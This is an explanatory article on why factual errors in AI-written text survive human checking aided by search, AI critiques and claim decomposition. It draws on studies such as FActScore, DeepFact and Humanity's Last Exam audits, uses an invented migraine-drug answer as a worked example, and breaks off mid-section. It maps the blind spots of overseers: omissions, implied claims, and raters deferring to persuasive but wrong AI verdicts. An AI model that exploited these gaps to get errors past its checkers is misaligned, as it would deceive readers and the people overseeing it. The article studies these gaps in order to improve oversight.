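# Factual errors that survive assisted human verification

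## What assisted verification checks

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write fluent answers that mix true and false statements. Developers and researchers hire people to check how many of the statements are false, which is slow work. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to check AI-written biographies. Texts of 110 to 155 words contained 26 to 41 separate pieces of information on average, and checking each text cost about $4.

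People who check texts for accuracy often use search results, an AI-written critique or a list of the text's claims to help them. This is assisted verification, and the person still gives the verdict. In automatic checking, a program gives the verdict, often by much the same steps, and people are involved mainly to test the program. The two are easy to confuse because researchers build automatic checkers by copying what human checkers do, then give people the output of those programs as an aid.

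### What the verdicts are for

The most direct use of assisted verification is to score models. Checkers review a sample of answers, and developers can compare models by the share of statements that pass. Companies still publish figures on factual errors, though the human role in producing them varies. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, then counted how often the new model made any error in them and how often it repeated the reported one. This sample leaves out conversations in which no user noticed a mistake.

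A gold label is a human verdict that researchers treat as correct when they score models or automatic checkers, and a set of gold labels is a gold standard. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built a gold standard from 1,918 sentences in answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters with special training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the gold label. The researchers excluded any sentence that at least one of these raters thought contained nothing to check. They reviewed some of the labels by hand, found them very accurate, and used the set to grade an AI checker and several hundred less specialised raters. If two of the three gold raters label a false sentence accurate, it is scored as true, and a checker who catches the error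 is marked wrong.

Gold labels are also used to decide whether an automatic checker can be trusted. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared SAFE, a program that checks claims by searching the web, with crowdworkers' labels on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed 72% of the time. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, they judged SAFE right in 76. OpenAI ran a similar comparison for the AI grader behind the error rates in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). People and the grader agreed on 75% of claims, and OpenAI staff who reviewed the disagreements mostly sided with the grader, concluding that it tended to find more errors than the people did. The people judged only claims that the grader had already picked out of the answers, so they never assessed an error that the grader had not turned into a claim.

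People also check model outputs during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers tune the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, warns that systematic flaws in human evaluation become dangerous when training optimises strongly against them. The worry for factual text is that a surviving error, meaning one still in the text after verification has passed it, earns the model the same reward as a true statement.

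### Search

Jain and colleagues illustrate their assistant, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a sentence stating that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The assistant splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily requirement. It sends a search engine a query for each claim, and each query returns about five results, each with a web page and a short snippet. It then selects quotations from the snippets. One, from a review of berries, gives 5 to 50 mg per 100 g for fresh strawberries. Another gives the adult requirement as 40 mg a day, and a third, from a US government food database, gives 58.8 mg per 100 g. The person checking the sentence sees this material above it, opens pages or runs more searches if needed, and chooses a label.

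The fullest display also contains the assistant's reasoning, its verdict (accurate) and its confidence (95%). The researchers could switch these parts on and off, and the choice matters a good deal because some parts help a checker and others mislead. Even in this easy item, the reasoning uses only the 58.8 mg figure, so a person has to read the quotations to find that some strawberries supply an eighth of the daily requirement.

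### Critique

McAleese and colleagues studied how people review computer code, not prose. In one example, ChatGPT is asked to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a permitted directory. Its solution tests whether the file's path begins with the directory's name. The critic, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to find faults, quotes that line and comments that the test is insecure because a link inside the directory can lead outside it, and that a more robust function exists.

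The human reviewer starts from a form that already contains AI-written comments and can keep, delete or reword each one, or write new ones. OpenAI's contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. The routine is much the same for factual prose. An AI lists the statements it suspects and gives its reasons, and the person accepts or rejects each one or adds others. Judging a comment requires looking at one marked place, while adding one requires finding an error from scratch.

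### Decomposition

The atomic-claim score comes from Min and colleagues. An atomic claim (they write "atomic fact") is a short statement with one piece of information, split out of a longer text so that a checker can judge it alone. Whole sentences are too coarse for this. In their ChatGPT biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, and a single verdict on such a sentence is wrong about part of it.

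The researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, split each biography into atomic claims, and freelancers revised the split. Other freelancers then compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or, if it had nothing to do with the request, irrelevant. For example, one biography of the baseball player Eric Hacker listed him as the International League's Pitcher of the Year. Wikipedia lists him as Pitcher of the Week, so the claim is not supported. Assisted verification is designed to catch this kind of error, a stated error, which is a false statement that appears in the text.

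The score for one answer $y$ is the share of its atomic claims $A_y$ that a chosen knowledge source $C$ supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, 71.5%. The calculation gives these figures only if the denominator includes irrelevant claims, which therefore lower a score as much as false ones do.

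Min and colleagues say the formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. The researchers add that the score measures how much of an answer's content is correct but not what the answer leaves out, and that it may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception.

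The method is still widely used, though usually with a language model in place of the freelancers. In *It's All Training* (2026), a model splits the answers into claims and judges them, and the score is again the share of claims that are supported. The labels vary a little between papers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has an AI verifier label each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and counts only supported claims in an answer's favour. *Beyond Precision* (2026) keeps the share of supported claims and adds a second score for facts that the answer leaves out. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) traces the method's successors from SAFE, which extended it beyond biographies, to VeriScore, whose designers objected to treating every atomic claim as checkable.

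There is no settled rule for how finely to split a text into claims. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, ask that an atomic claim be indivisible, keep the original meaning, be worth verifying and make sense without its context. Their human annotators first set aside opinions, instructions and filler, which left 2,484 of 2,907 sentences to split. These requirements can conflict. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a claim that Ann Jansson won an athletics medal. If the split drops the detail that she is a Swedish footballer, a checker can find support for the claim on a page about a different Ann Jansson. They also cite a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 under one splitting method to 32.9 under another. Because that number is the denominator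 of the score, two careful checkers can agree on every fact and still give the same text different scores.

### Labels

Jain and colleagues gave their raters more labels than most studies do. Raters could mark a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported (the evidence is lacking), disputed (reputable sources conflict) or not needing a source, and they could also decline to judge. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate, and a claim counted as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it. Taken literally, that last rule would count a claim as accurate even if nobody had the evidence to contradict it, although raters could use the label "unsupported" instead.

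For the analysis, the researchers reduced the labels to two, counting unsupported, disputed and needs-no-source claims all as inaccurate. This is common practice, but it hides differences between the claims. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims from PerplexityAI that their freelancers had marked as not supported. A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. The relevant page as a whole counted against another seven, often because it didn't mention something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. Five claims were subjective, the freelancers had mislabeled three, one was irrelevant, and Wikipedia was inconsistent on the last. The sample is small and comes from one system, but "not supported" clearly covers a good deal besides "false".

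### The Velorin answer

Velorin is an invented migraine drug, and what follows is an invented AI answer about it.

1. "Velorin was approved in 2019."
2. "In a trial of 2,000 patients it halved the risk of a severe attack."
3. "Patients who took it for the full year had fewer attacks than those who stopped early, so staying on it prevents attacks."
4. "The maker's internal tests found no effect on the liver."

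Suppose every fact reported in sentences 1 to 3 is true, but the answer never mentions that Velorin is dangerous for anyone taking a common blood thinner. A checker who decomposes the answer and keeps only the reported facts ends up with five atomic claims.

| Atomic claim | Sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Velorin received approval in 2019 | 1 | Supported |
| The Velorin trial had 2,000 patients | 2 | Supported |
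| Velorin halved the risk of a severe attack in that trial | 2 | Supported |
| Patients who took Velorin for the full year had fewer attacks than those who stopped early | 3 | Supported |
| The maker's internal tests found no effect on the liver | 4 | No evidence for or against |

Four of five claims is 80%, which is higher than the score of any of the three systems Min and colleagues tested. The score depends somewhat on how the checker counts claims. A checker who didn't split sentence 2 would get three out of four, or 75%, and one who dropped claims that nobody can check would get 100%. A reader who saw any of these scores would not suspect what is wrong with the answer.

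The missing warning about the blood thinner is an omission: information the reader needed, whose absence changes what they would believe or do. Sentence 2 states that Velorin halved the risk of a severe attack but leaves out the original risk. This invites the implied claim that the drug spares many patients a severe attack. An implied claim is one that a reader reasonably takes from a text although no sentence states it. The "so" in sentence 3 makes a linking claim, which is a claim that one fact causes, follows from, comes before or explains another. This one may be false, since patients whose attacks continued had the most reason to stop early. Sentence 4 is a no-source claim, meaning the checker can reach no evidence for or against it. The answer loses the same fifth of its score whether the liver tests were clean, alarming or never done.

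## How researchers find the errors that checkers missed

Suppose a second person checks the Velorin answer by the same routine and also marks four of its five claims as supported. The two checkers agree, but neither has noticed that the answer omits the warning about the blood thinner. Whether a second checker helps depends on why the first one missed the error.

### Slips and blind spots

A slip is a miss that happens by chance, as when a tired checker misreads a date or skips the page that would have settled the matter. A second checker, or the same checker on another day, may well catch the error. A blind spot is a type of error that a process misses systematically, so repeating the process or adding similar checkers does not help. Omissions are a blind spot of claim-by-claim checking because a missing sentence never appears on the list of claims.

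Suppose a set of texts contains 50 errors, and each checker has an 80% chance of catching each one, independently of the other checkers. One checker finds about 40, two find about 48 between them, and three find nearly all 50. If the texts also contain 50 errors that this kind of checker never catches, three checkers still find about 50 of the 100, and more checkers would find almost no others.

Researchers often defend a gold standard by reporting how often its raters agreed. In this example, two checkers give the same verdict on 68% of the first 50 errors, since both catch 64% and both miss 4%. On the other 50 they always agree, because both miss every one. Their agreement over all 100 errors is therefore 84%, so the blind spot makes the labels look better. High agreement is decent evidence that slips are rare, but it is no evidence about errors that every rater misses.

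Agreement between annotators can understate their errors. In a pilot reported in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked AI-written research reports. Those brought in for a second opinion often deferred to the first annotator if their own specialism was even slightly different. This can raise agreement without making any label more accurate.

A different checking process may not have the same blind spots as the original one. For example, a pharmacist who asked what a migraine patient needs to know would probably notice what the Velorin answer leaves out. To find surviving errors, researchers therefore need something the original checkers lacked, such as knowledge of where the errors are, more time, or a checker that works differently.

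### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure misses is to plant errors, called seeded errors, and count how many the checkers catch. The researcher knows where every seeded error is, so can count even those that all the checkers miss. A process's sensitivity is the share of real errors of a given type that it catches.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) seeded errors in research papers to test AI systems that write peer reviews. No person gave a verdict in the test, so its results describe only automatic checkers. A program picked out places in a paper where an error could go, such as an equation or a paragraph arguing for a claim. An AI model rewrote some of these passages and explained the error in each, and another model discarded changes that looked like typos or did no harm. The seeded errors were false claims, faulty reasoning, flawed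 experiments and small changes to the mathematics. A review system got credit for an error if one of its comments quoted the altered passage and an AI judge decided that the comment identified the same problem.

The best configuration was OpenAIReview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAIReview is an open-source program that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. On 24 papers from eight fields, it caught 71.6% of the seeded errors, including 85.2% of the flawed experiments, 83.3% of the false claims and 70.0% of the faulty reasoning, but only 47.3% of the small changes to the mathematics.

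The researchers also ran OpenAIReview with six different models and counted an error as caught if at least one model caught it. This pooled sensitivity was 83.3%, so the other five models caught about two-fifths of the errors GPT-5.5 had missed. Individually, the six models caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the seeded errors. If their misses had been independent, all six would have missed only 0.7% of the errors, the product of their miss rates, but they all missed 16.7%. Some errors are evidently hard for all of these models, and a seventh similar model would probably catch few of them.

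Some of the seeded errors that all six models missed may not be valid errors. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 seeded errors by hand and judged 33 to be valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. The seven doubtful seeds make up 17.5% of that sample, which is close to the share that all six models missed, but the study does not show whether they are the same seeds.

Pooling the comments also pools their false alarms. The benchmark could not count these, because a comment on an unaltered passage might point to a real flaw in the original paper. The researchers gathered partial evidence by making OpenAIReview publicly available online. Users voted down 283 of its comments, and an AI judge classed 109 of those as false positives. In assisted verification, a person would have to separate the real errors from the false alarms, so the pooled 83.3% is an upper limit on what that person could catch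 from the comments alone.

Seeding measures only the types of error that somebody thought to plant. AI models wrote the errors in this benchmark and AI models looked for them, and the researchers warn that the errors may be easy for AI to notice. If so, sensitivity to the errors that human experts care about would be lower than 71.6%.

### Checking the same items again

In a re-audit, someone rechecks labels that have already passed verification, with more time, better evidence or more expertise than the first checkers had. Because the errors occurred naturally, researchers don't have to guess in advance what they look like.

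Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that developers use to score AI models. Each question has an official answer, called its gold label. People with graduate degrees reviewed the questions before release. But the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the reviewers mainly checked whether questions fitted the guidelines and did not have to verify the full reasoning behind each answer.

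An earlier step probably made these errors more common. Contributors could submit a short-answer question only if every leading AI model they tried it on got it wrong. When the official answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly was marked wrong, so this filter let wrong official answers through more easily than right ones. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

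In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's biology and chemistry answers with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set of questions. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

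The exam's makers then had experts review a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to the outside estimate, when they counted a question as faulty if even one expert disagreed. For the whole public set, they estimate an error rate of 15.4%, based on audits in which students from leading US universities fully solved samples of 200 questions and then debated the problems with the authors and organisers.

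The makers also revised the exam after its release. They ran a bug bounty, in which outsiders reported wrong answers and organisers checked each report, and they removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search. They have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to keep correcting and extending.

The gap between 18% and 29% is partly a dispute about what counts as an error. The makers argue that one reviewer may know a decades-old paper that the others have never seen, which is a good reason not to trust a lone dissenter. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, and that in some multiple-choice questions the right answer is only the most plausible option offered. The first argument seems strong to the extent that reviewers discuss their disagreements. The argument from unpublished experiments is weaker. Such an answer may well be right, but neither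 an outside auditor nor anyone using the exam to score a model can tell it from a mistake. Even by the makers' lower figure, roughly one answer in six is in dispute after several rounds of expert review.

### Comparing processes that work differently

Re-auditing everything takes a lot of work, so researchers often run a second, different kind of process and look only at the disagreements. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI reviews with the published human reviews of 70 conference papers. On average, humans and AI both commented on 7 paragraphs of a paper, humans alone raised 9 more points, and AI alone raised 15. Humans wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about matters such as novelty, while AI wrote a disproportionate share of those about experiments and mathematics. There was no answer key, so some comments may be mistaken, but two processes that overlap so little are unlikely to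 miss all the same errors.

Huang and colleagues used an AI checker to look for wrong labels in published gold standards. They ran their checker, DeepFact-Eval, on 200 sentences from ExpertQA, a set of AI answers labelled by human experts, and it disagreed with 90 of the labels. They set aside 14 sentences that contained nothing to check, drew 30 of the other 76, and asked experts to judge these without seeing either verdict. The experts agreed with the AI checker on 28 of the 30, but they could use search engines and AI tools, so their verdicts were not fully independent of AI.

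The result was more mixed on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with the evidence for each label attached. The AI checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of those cases, the attached evidence did not support the label. One claim labelled true was that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The attached study found no convincing link for the gene's common variants, but it also reported a rare variant that was more frequent among patients. Experts could settle only 10 of the other 17 cases, and they preferred the AI checker's account in four of them.

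Nobody re-examined the labels that the AI checker agreed with. If a label and the checker were wrong in the same way, the error stayed in the gold standard. The comparison of SAFE with crowdworkers has the same gap, because Wei and colleagues also reviewed only disagreements. Reviewing only disagreements also biases the result, because it can raise a checker's measured accuracy but never lower it. DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy on SciFact rose from 84.6% to 94.7% in this way. Part of that rise comes from assuming that the seven cases the experts could not settle would split the same way as the 10 they settled.

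### Estimating the total from overlap

Researchers can also use the overlap between the errors two checkers found to estimate how many both missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one checker finds 40 errors in a text and another, working separately, finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The second checker found half of the first checker's errors. If that checker is equally likely to find any error, the 30 are also half of all the errors in the text, so the estimated total $\hat{N}$ is

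$$\hat{N} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together the two found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 should remain.

Suppose the text contains 15 more errors of a type that neither checker can detect, such as omissions. The checkers' counts and overlap stay the same, so the estimate remains 60 although the true total is 75. This means 25 errors remain undetected, rather than the estimated 10. The first checker's sensitivity appears to be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but is actually 40 out of 75, or 53%.

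A milder form of this problem arises whenever some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 60 errors and each checker finds 80% of the easy half and 20% of the hard half. Each then finds 30, and they have about 20 in common, which gives an estimate of about 44. The estimate is instead too high when checkers divide the work, for example with one concentrating on numbers and the other on quotations, because their overlap is small. Two people who use the same search engine and instructions are probably closer to the first case, so it is safest to treat their estimate as a minimum.

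### Experts against hidden claims

The main DeepFact study combines seeding with repeated audits. Specialists checked deep research reports, which are long syntheses that an AI agent writes after searching the literature. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a hard claim can take hours to check.

Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published in the field they would be checking. Each student wrote six research questions, three AI systems produced the reports, and the student chose the one report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, which implies only five students, in fields ranging from control theory to public health.

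The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest. To make false ones, they altered real sentences from the reports, copying the kinds of mistake AI systems had made in the pilot. Collection errors concern where information comes from. In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, the researchers swapped the names of two papers so that each got credit for the other's finding. Analysis errors misread or wrongly combine the evidence. For example, the researchers changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. Generalisation errors claim more than the evidence supports. In one report, perseverance was among several factors linked to language learners' listening scores. The researchers changed the sentence to make perseverance the primary factor, with little influence from motivation or age.

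This method takes little work because the researchers only had to confirm that each edit introduced an error. For the true claims, they chose sentences with an explicit citation and a narrow scope, and both an AI model and a person checked these against the cited source. They planned one supported claim for every four unsupported ones, and the final test set had 23 supported and 120 unsupported claims. The experts knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

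In the first round, the experts worked without AI help and got 87 of the 143 hidden claims right (60.8%), despite reporting high confidence. Marking every hidden claim as unsupported would have scored 84%.

The counts also give a range for the experts' sensitivity, assuming that the score reflects only the choice between supported and unsupported. The experts got 56 claims wrong, at most 23 of which can have been true. They therefore passed between 33 and 56 of the 120 seeded errors, so their sensitivity was between 53% and 73%.

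Three rounds of auditing followed, each with a stronger AI checker, though the experts did not know how good any of the checkers was. In each round, the checker judged the claims and gave reasons wherever its verdict differed from the current label. The expert then decided whether the AI's case was stronger than the case for the existing label, and any accepted change went into the next version of the labels. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first audit, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

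The researchers also tracked how verdicts on the hidden claims changed when an expert audited an AI checker. The shares below are from the first audit round, and the last column converts them into numbers of claims.

| Expert alone | AI checker | Expert after the audit | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
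| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0.0% | 0 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0.0% | 0 |

The experts usually settled disagreements with the AI correctly. They accepted 32 of its 40 valid corrections and rejected 19 of its 23 mistaken challenges. The AI checker was right on 104 claims, or 73%, and the expert and the AI together did better than either one alone.

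However, on the 16 claims that the expert and the AI checker both got wrong, the expert never corrected the mistake. The procedure makes this outcome almost certain, because an expert re-examines a claim only if the AI checker disagrees with the label, and there is no disagreement when both accept a false claim. The 0% rate at which experts learned from a wrong AI therefore reflects the rules of the audit more than any inability to learn from a flawed argument.

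A stronger AI checker can reopen such a case by disagreeing later. Wrong labels remained on 28 hidden claims after the first audit and on 13 after the third. The expert had settled disputes wrongly on 12 of the 28, so later rounds must have corrected at least three of the other 16, which were shared misses. Huang and colleagues also had AI checkers audit one another, and it made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker one did the auditing. They conclude that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's judgement does. If that's right, a better auditor working from the same search results would correct few shared misses.

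Accuracy after three rounds fell from 90.9% to 76.2% when the researchers simulated auditing only a random quarter of the disputes in each round, and to 89.5% when they simulated auditing three-quarters. The experts spent 65.5% of their time on the first round of unaided checking, more than on all three audits combined.

These figures are limited as measures of assisted verification. The 60.8% figure is for experts without AI help, so only the later rounds count as assisted. Experts saw the same claims in every round, and no comparison group rechecked them without AI, so some of the gain may come from the extra time rather than the AI's arguments. The mix of hidden claims is also far from natural, since about 84% of them were false, while the final labels mark 27.0% of the other test claims as unsupported. The accuracy figures therefore depend mostly on how often experts catch a planted error,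 and only slightly on how often they wrongly reject a true claim. Every hidden claim is a sentence in the report, so the study did not test whether experts notice omissions.

About a month later, the experts relabelled the ordinary claims with all the AI verdicts visible, and 92.7% of their new labels matched the old ones. This suggests that slips were uncommon by then, but the labels would also have matched if the expert and all three AI checkers had missed an error.

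## How search results, AI critiques and explanations change what checkers catch

The DeepFact specialists judged every claim on their own before an AI checker challenged any of their verdicts. In most assisted verification, the person reads the search results, critique or explanation before deciding, so the aid affects where they look. Suppose an AI critique of the Velorin answer flags the figure of 2,000 patients as doubtful, and the checker looks up the trial. This helps if the figure is wrong, but it leaves the checker with less time, and probably less inclination, to question the "so" in sentence 3 or ask what the answer leaves out. If the critique also marks everything else as accurate, the checker has even less reason to look further.

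Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's wrong verdict when the person would have done better alone. To measure it, researchers need to compare a group that has the aid with a group that doesn't, and count separately the items the assistant got wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

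### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues first had 475 people judge the 1,918 chatbot sentences without help. Individual raters matched the gold label 75.1% of the time, while the AI checker matched it 87.7% of the time. They ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the unaided raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

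They then recruited ten groups, averaging 72 people, to judge the less certain sentences. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows results for three of the groups on the 280 hardest sentences, based on individual rather than majority verdicts.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
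| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. (The caption of one of the paper's charts puts the unaided group at 69.3%, but 67.3% is the figure in the statistical tests, and it is what the two right-hand columns average out to.)

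Showing search results with selected quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This makes sense if the AI sometimes finds the right page but draws the wrong conclusion, as when its reasoning about strawberries ignored the low figure in its own quotations. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they gained the most on sentences it got right but lost about 16 points on those it got wrong.

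In the other groups, showing the AI's overall verdict alone did not cause a statistically clear loss in accuracy when the verdict was wrong, but showing it with a confidence score did. Search results without selected quotations made little difference to accuracy (68.7%). One group saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, which avoided over-reliance but left accuracy at 64.9%, perhaps because there was so much text that people ignored it. People over-relied on the AI even though the interface warned them in several places that it could be wrong, and in a follow-up, a bonus for accurate ratings did not reduce over-reliance.

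A small formula shows why total accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of harm. Let $q$ be the share of items on which the assistant is right, $g$ the points of accuracy that people gain on those items, and $l$ the points they lose on the rest. The change in total accuracy is

$$\Delta = q\,g - (1-q)\,l$$

For the display with reasoning and verdicts, $g$ is 14.7, $l$ is about 16.5 and $q$ is 0.605, so the total rises by 2.4 points. If the assistant were right on 90% of items and $g$ and $l$ stayed the same, the total would rise by almost 12 points, but the raters would still misjudge more than half of the items the assistant got wrong, compared with 38.5% when working alone.

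Adding raters doesn't fix the errors that a misleading verdict causes. Suppose three people vote on each sentence, their errors are independent and every sentence is equally hard. Unaided raters who are right 61.5% of the time produce a correct majority 67% of the time. If a misleading verdict lowers their accuracy to 45%, the majority is correct only 43% of the time, so some errors that a majority vote would have corrected now survive it.

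There is also a good case for assistance in the same experiments. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent only the other 280 sentences to people. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence, better than the AI alone. Part of the second gain may come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. Still, the raters improved the combined labels even though they were less accurate than the AI overall.

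At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 labels are still wrong after this process. About 125 of them, or three-quarters, are on sentences that no person checked because the AI was confident. Better evidence displays can't reduce that number, because raters never see these sentences. Some of the 125 will be true sentences that the AI rejected, which are labeling mistakes but not surviving factual errors.

In a later wave, the same pool of raters had had more practice, some on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Working alone, they were now right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 hardest, they scored 74.1% unaided, and the evidence display no longer made a clear difference. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Raters could take part in more than one condition, so the comparison is less clean than the earlier one. But the result fits the explanation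 that as people get better at working alone, an assistant has less room to improve their accuracy and its mistakes can lower it more. Across the whole set, where the AI is usually right, assisted raters still did better than unassisted ones, though not better than the AI.

In all of these results, raters judged one target sentence at a time, though they could see the rest of the chatbot's response. The researchers chose this design because it made good gold labels easier to collect. A rater in this experiment could have questioned the "so" in the Velorin answer, because the whole inference is in sentence 3. Raters would still miss the omitted blood-thinner warning, as they would with a list of claims, and they would miss most errors that arise from how two sentences fit together. The researchers also merged the labels for false and unsupported sentences, so the accuracy figures don't show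 which of the two the evidence helped with.

### Passages, full sources and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids. They asked 162 members of the US public to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers. On average, 30% of these were errors the researchers had planted, such as placing one study in Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation of the answer but no access to the article.

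| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as true | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| True answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |

The third and fourth rows can be calculated from the first two, given that 30% of the answers were false. The differences in total accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in sensitivity are too large for that. People who read explanations caught about two in five seeded errors, while those with the full article caught about three in four. The explanation readers were just as confident and almost twice as fast.

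Total accuracy depends heavily on the mix of true and false answers. If only 5% of the answers had been false, which may be closer to the error rate in good AI text, and each group had still accepted true and false answers at its original rates, the explanation group would have been right about 95% of the time, the full-article group 90% and the paragraph group 84%. The explanation group would have ranked first even though it let the most errors through.

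The design puts explanations at a disadvantage in one respect. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted that AI to justify the answer. For some false answers it explained why they were wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. A real assistant would object to more of the errors, so the result applies better to errors the assistant fails to spot, which it will defend as fluently as true answers.

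For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to the animal, the paragraph group was somewhat less accurate than the full-article group, though the difference was not statistically clear. The paragraph group also tended to reject answers it couldn't confirm. Checkers who work only from snippets may therefore miss fewer errors but reject more correct answers.

### Newer assistants

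Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two other kinds of help on 3,957 items, including factual questions, reasoning problems and records of AI systems behaving deceptively. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three raters. In the first, a Claude Sonnet model offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from deferring to its top answer. In the second, a Gemini model split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others for the person.

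Total accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But on items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. With candidate answers, raters got about 220 fewer items right among those the model got wrong, and about 190 more right among those it got right.

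People seem to have mostly reviewed the answers in front of them. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one deception test and 16% on a test of emotional understanding in conversations. On a set of cultural knowledge questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people usually had none left to answer from scratch.

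Shi and colleagues do not present these effects as causal, because the comparisons between conditions are observational. The assistants also had no search tool, whereas the benchmark models could search on the factual questions. That probably explains some of the worst results, such as a fall of 26.3 points with candidate answers on one factual test. Even so, the pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found with an older model and a different interface, and shuffling the candidates was not enough to prevent it.

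### Searching

A series of experiments on news readers suggests that search results can mislead people even though they come without a verdict. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge popular news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common rating counted as the right answer.

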